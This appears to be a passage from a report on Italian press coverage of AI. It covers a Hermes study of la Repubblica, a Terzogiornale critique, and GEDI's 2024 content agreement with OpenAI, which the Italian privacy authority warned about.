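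That judgement relies on only 54 articles from la Repubblica over three months, compared with 200 from the Corriere over two months. (The study also gives 56, but 54 fits its total.) Carrer and Chiusi left out the supplements, so their findings are not direct evidence about Il Venerdì. They also noticed that even la Repubblica mostly asked economists, philosophers and editors about AI, and seldom let workers affected by AI speak for themselves.

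Terzogiornale, an Italian online magazine, takes almost the opposite view and calls la Repubblica a "house organ" of the Silicon Valley platforms. The article mentions a labour dispute then under way in Hollywood, which dates it to 2023. Its main evidence is a technology week in Turin where Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Chesky, of Airbnb, spoke unchallenged. A newspaper's reporters can criticise the technology companies while its publisher courts them.

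In September 2024, a month after the last article in the Hermes study, GEDI announced an agreement to make its newspapers' content available to ChatGPT users. In November the Italian privacy authority warned GEDI that sharing its archives with OpenAI could break European data-protection law, because the archives contain a lot of personal information about people in the news. GEDI replied that the agreement did not involve selling personal data and that the project had not yet started. Its present status is unclear, and the extracts from Staglianò's books do not mention the agreement. OFCS's *La dignità fondante del lavoro tra realtà e mito* reports rumours that GEDI may be sold to a Greek group.
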